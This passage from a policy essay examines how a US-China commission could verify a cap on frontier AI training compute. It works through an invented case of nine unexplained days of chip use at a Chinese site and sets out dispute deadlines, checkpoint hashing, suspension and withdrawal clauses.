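The milder proposal closest to a commission is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It proposes a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and consultations between the two countries after an incident. Its format is modeled on the MMCA, a forum in which the American and Chinese militaries discuss their encounters at sea. Another think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends that Washington use the current dialogue between the two countries to prepare verification measures.

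A promise has to be precise before anyone can verify it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese, American and European researchers, examines how to turn general aims into concrete claims that outsiders can test. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for inspectors to check, but they can work with a declaration that one training run used 350,000 chips for 74 days. Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

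*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, by which it means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. (The Trump administration uses the word for all AI.) The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Governments would look for hidden chips partly through challenge inspections, which they could request at short notice because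 of a specific suspicion.

The draft also provides for enforcement through sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting attempts to build superintelligence. Removing these measures would matter most for countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, but they would allow economic sanctions where milder incentives fail. They estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would catch up, probably within a couple of years. On that view, a purely bilateral agreement can only delay the development of superintelligence, however well its commission works.

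Leaving out sanctions would matter less between the United States and China, the two leading members. Neither can outvote the other on a council of two, so the council could hardly have punished either of them anyway. Each could still restrict trade on its own. But neither would have accepted in advance that the other might disrupt a forbidden project, which would weaken deterrence somewhat. Sabotage would also be much harder to defend legally, because countermeasures must not involve force.

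In a commission that acts by consensus, deadlock hurts whichever side needs a decision. If the commission has to arrange inspections, that is the side that suspects a violation. Requiring developers to get approval before they train might partly make up for this, because deadlock over an approval hurts the side that wants to train. But either country could hold up harmless runs to slow down its competitor, and both would be tempted to.

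The low limit in the draft also leaves little time for diplomacy. A site with 350,000 chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two hours. No commission can meet that quickly, so nearly everything would depend on the inspectors and devices already at the site. Under the placeholder cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the same site would need about 83 days, which is long enough for a dispute procedure to be useful.

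### Nine unexplained days

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on the $10^{27}$ cap. Each country declares the work of its large sites every 90 days, and the other's inspectors then read sealed power sensors there. Each also has a quota of inspections like New START's, and either can call a session of the commission.

A Chinese company declares that its 350,000 chips spent 74 days on a single training run of $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and were idle for the other 16 days. The sensors show 83 busy days, which is 12% more work than the company declared. In the nine extra days the chips could have done

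$$350{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If this work belonged to the declared run, the total would be about $1.01 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, just over the cap. But with a 5% measurement error, the true total could be anywhere from $9.6 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.06 \times 10^{27}$, so the commission can't tell from the readings alone whether the company broke the cap. If the work belonged to a separate secret model, that model has used only about a ninth of the compute the cap allows. The company could supply the rest in 74 days by using the whole site, which is before the next routine sensor reading in 90 days.

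New START's deadlines would be too slow here. If American analysts take a week to check the readings, and the session starts 45 days after the date they propose, at least 52 of the 74 days have gone before anyone sits down. A faster procedure might allow five days for a written answer, seven more to convene, three to get inspectors to the site and seven to analyse what they find:

| Step | Evidence the Americans have | Who can block it | Self-help added at this step |
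|---|---|---|---|
| **Query, day 7** | The sensor readings and the declaration | Nobody can block the question, but China can give an empty answer | Closer watching by satellite and intelligence services |
| **Session, by day 19** | China's written answer, due on day 12 | China, by staying away | Publishing the readings; trade and diplomatic measures that break no obligation |
| **Inspection, by day 22** | A new chip count and sensor reading, and any training records the company shows | China, by closing the site or withholding the records | Withholding similar information about American sites |
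| **Deadline, day 29** | The results of the checks, or a documented refusal | China can block a joint finding but not the date | Suspending the cap, if the breach is serious enough; notice of withdrawal |

The early steps, a written query followed by an invitation to a session, also meet the legal conditions for taking countermeasures later.

#### The company repeated some work

Perhaps the company made an honest mistake. Faulty chips corrupted the model partway through the run, so the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated nine days of training. Whoever filled in the declaration counted only the training that went into the finished model.

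China gives this explanation on day 12. The two sides then agree that the failure log, the checkpoints from the abandoned stretch and a test on the trusted cluster would confirm it. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips and watch the company hand over the checkpoints. The cluster reruns a few randomly chosen parts of the abandoned work and gets matching results. By day 29 the Americans have good evidence about what happened during the nine days.

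Inspectors need the records because they would learn very little about the computations from the visit alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that checking extremely sensitive work would first require serious investment in security. Frontier training runs are among the most sensitive kinds of commercial computing.

The two governments might still disagree about whether discarded work counts towards the cap. Counting it would put the company about 1% over the cap for work that gained it nothing, but never counting it would let a cheat train a second model, call it a failed attempt and keep the weights. The commission could settle this with an agreed statement, as the ABM commission did for radars. The statement might exempt discarded work if the company reported the failure within five days, kept the abandoned checkpoints and let inspectors replay samples of them. Either government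 could block the statement, but both have a reason to want one because both have companies whose training runs fail.

#### The company trained a secret model

Now suppose the company used the nine days to start training a secret model on its government's orders. China gives the same answer on day 12. At the session, its delegation adds that the company deleted the abandoned checkpoints to save disk space.

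An honest company might well have done that. Inspectors who visit on day 22 will find 350,000 chips doing permitted work, and Washington cannot tell whether a violation occurred.

A real failure and a secret run would look different if the company had been required to send Washington a hash of every checkpoint on the day it was saved. Washington would hold hashes covering all 83 busy days after a real failure, but only 74 after a secret run, unless the company had sent hashes of invented files for the other nine. Replaying the training would probably expose that deception, because starting from one invented file would not produce the next.

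Even with this evidence, the commission couldn't record a violation over China's objection. The Americans could show that the company had done nine days of undeclared work. That breaches the duty to declare but not the cap, so a proportionate response would have to be modest.

This is better for the Americans than it sounds, because they have caught the run early. The secret model still needs the equivalent of 74 days of training at this site, and the company can't do that training there unnoticed if Washington receives daily readings. They would be more useful than a promise to delete the weights, because nobody could fully verify the deletion.

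A determined violator would move the work elsewhere, perhaps abroad. Chinese developers rent computing power in Southeast Asian data centers with advanced American chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all of that capacity. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts these services, and some operators that already provide them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Washington could learn from their applications about sites that China's declarations leave out.

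Refusing permission is also a form of self-help, as it would break no obligation unless a trade deal guaranteed the service. But the threat works only if Washington would otherwise grant permission. If Washington would refuse anyway to protect its technological lead, China loses nothing more by cheating. Withholding chips may also have become a less effective threat. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence.

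#### China refuses to answer

China might instead give no answer, skip the session and turn the inspectors away. The United States would still have the readings from day 0, any hashes it had already received and its satellite surveillance.

China's refusal should worry the US side much more if China keeps all its other sites open than if it has stopped every inspection in a quarrel over Taiwan. It should worry the US side even more if they had offered to look only at the records for the nine days.

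In either case, a secret run that took over the whole site on day 0 would reach the cap on day 74. The Americans could withhold information about their own sites at once as a countermeasure. Suspending the cap is harder, because general treaty law normally requires three months' notice. Unless the agreement had its own terms for this, the Americans would have to wait until after day 74 or claim special urgency and risk others finding that they were the ones in breach.

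#### If the site were in Texas

China would have the same rights over an American site but different ways to respond on its own. Release from the cap would help China less because it has fewer chips, and it couldn't withhold advanced chips from the country that designs most of them. It could slow its exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. InfoCom reports that after the September summit, the two governments were still working to address American concerns about shortages of these metals.

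The American government might also struggle to answer a query in five days. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. No US federal law requires developers to report even safety incidents. Both countries would need laws that let their governments get answers from companies before the commission's deadline.

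### Clauses to settle in advance

Once a dispute has begun, each government knows which rules would favour it, so the parties have to agree on the procedure beforehand.

In the invented case, the 29-day procedure leaves 45 days for a response. It would leave none at a site with a million chips, which could reach the cap in 29 days. The deadlines should therefore depend on how fast a site could break the rules. If the agreement required the procedure to end within a third of the time a site needs to reach the cap, the parties would have about four weeks in the invented case and ten days at the larger site. They would also need daily readings from the larger site, because inspectors who visit every 90 days could miss an entire run.

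Either party should be able to call a session without the other's agreement. The commission should also meet regularly, even when neither party has a complaint, so that attending doesn't look like a concession. If one delegation stays away, the other should be able to enter a dated statement and its evidence in the common record without anyone's consent.

Technical staff should handle day-to-day contact, because a political crisis can easily interrupt contact between senior officials. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. The staff will cost money, which governments have been slow to spend. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

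Both governments should hold copies of the evidence as it accumulates, including daily totals of chip time and hashes of checkpoints, so that if one government later refuses access, the other keeps what it has already received. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, likewise argues that records of a model's actions need not stay with the developer alone. The parties could also share the hashed traffic that Cankaya and colleagues describe as raw evidence of compute use.

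#### Counting unexplained time

The clause on refusal is probably the hardest to write. Presuming guilt would be unfair to a state with real secrets to protect, but if refusal had no consequences, a violator could avoid scrutiny by refusing. A middle course is to count unexplained chip time as training. The nine days would add $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to an account. If the account reached half the cap, the other party could suspend its own compliance with the cap without proving what the chips had done.

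At 12% every 90 days, the account would take more than a year to reach that level, which is plenty of time to correct a bookkeeping error. If China closed the whole site, each day would add $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the account would reach half the cap in

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26} - 1.1 \times 10^{26}}{1.2 \times 10^{25}} \approx 32\ \text{days}.$$

The United States could suspend the cap 32 days after the last reading, six weeks before a secret training run could exceed it. This wouldn't require any agreement within the commission. China could stop the countdown at any time by explaining the work or offering another check, such as measuring the site's power supply from outside the building.

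The account would need an allowance for measurement error. Otherwise, a compliant site whose sensors read 5% high would use up half the cap in under three years.

#### Suspension and exit

The agreement could list the steps an injured party may take, so that the other party doesn't mistake a lawful response for an escalation. The injured party might first stop sending daily totals, then close as many of its own sites as the other has closed, and only then suspend the cap. It would reverse each step once the other party complied again.

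The early steps are mild because a government that has given up inspections may not miss the information. Suspending the cap is serious, and it is hard to undo once either side has trained a larger model. Two weeks' notice before any such training would give the refusing party a last chance to open the site, and the Americans have time to give that notice in the hypothetical case.

Withdrawal needs different terms from suspension. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a four-month notice period. Under that rule, a party that gave notice on day 0 would remain bound for about 46 days after the secret run could have passed the cap, but a much shorter period would make it easier to leave on impulse. The parties could keep the four months and rely on the quicker right to suspend when something goes wrong.

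Inspections and sensor readings should continue during the notice period for withdrawal, and a party should still have to answer any query it received before giving notice. Otherwise, a violator could avoid answering a query by announcing its withdrawal.

### The objection that a commission gives false assurance

A commission might make matters worse by giving people a false sense of security. Delegations could meet on schedule, inspectors could count chips, and both governments could issue friendly statements while a secret training run went ahead in an undeclared building. Legislators might then see less need for intelligence work or for defences against the other side's AI.

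Supporters of verification have not fully answered this. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator. It also lists deliberate concealment as needing more investigation, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would verify that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. The politics are also difficult. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, said that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the two governments might create the most misleading kind of commission, one that meets regularly but has very little access.

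Part of the answer is to be clear about how much a clean record is worth. Say there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding a violation, and that the checks would expose one 30% of the time in a year. If a year passes and the checks find nothing, the chance of a hidden violation is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7\%.$$

With checks that work 90% of the time, the chance of a violation would fall to about 1%. A government would be wrong to treat a 7% chance as zero, and the commission can make that mistake less likely by never certifying that a country complies. It could instead publish how many sites the inspectors visited, how much chip time they could explain and which queries remain open. For the Chinese site, it would report that 74 of 83 days were explained.

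Some politicians will ignore those figures and quote the friendly statement, and no clause can prevent that. This is most dangerous if a government uses the commission as a reason to cut its own intelligence work, which is still the main way to find an undeclared building. But without a commission, the building would be no easier to find, and the Americans wouldn't know about the nine days.
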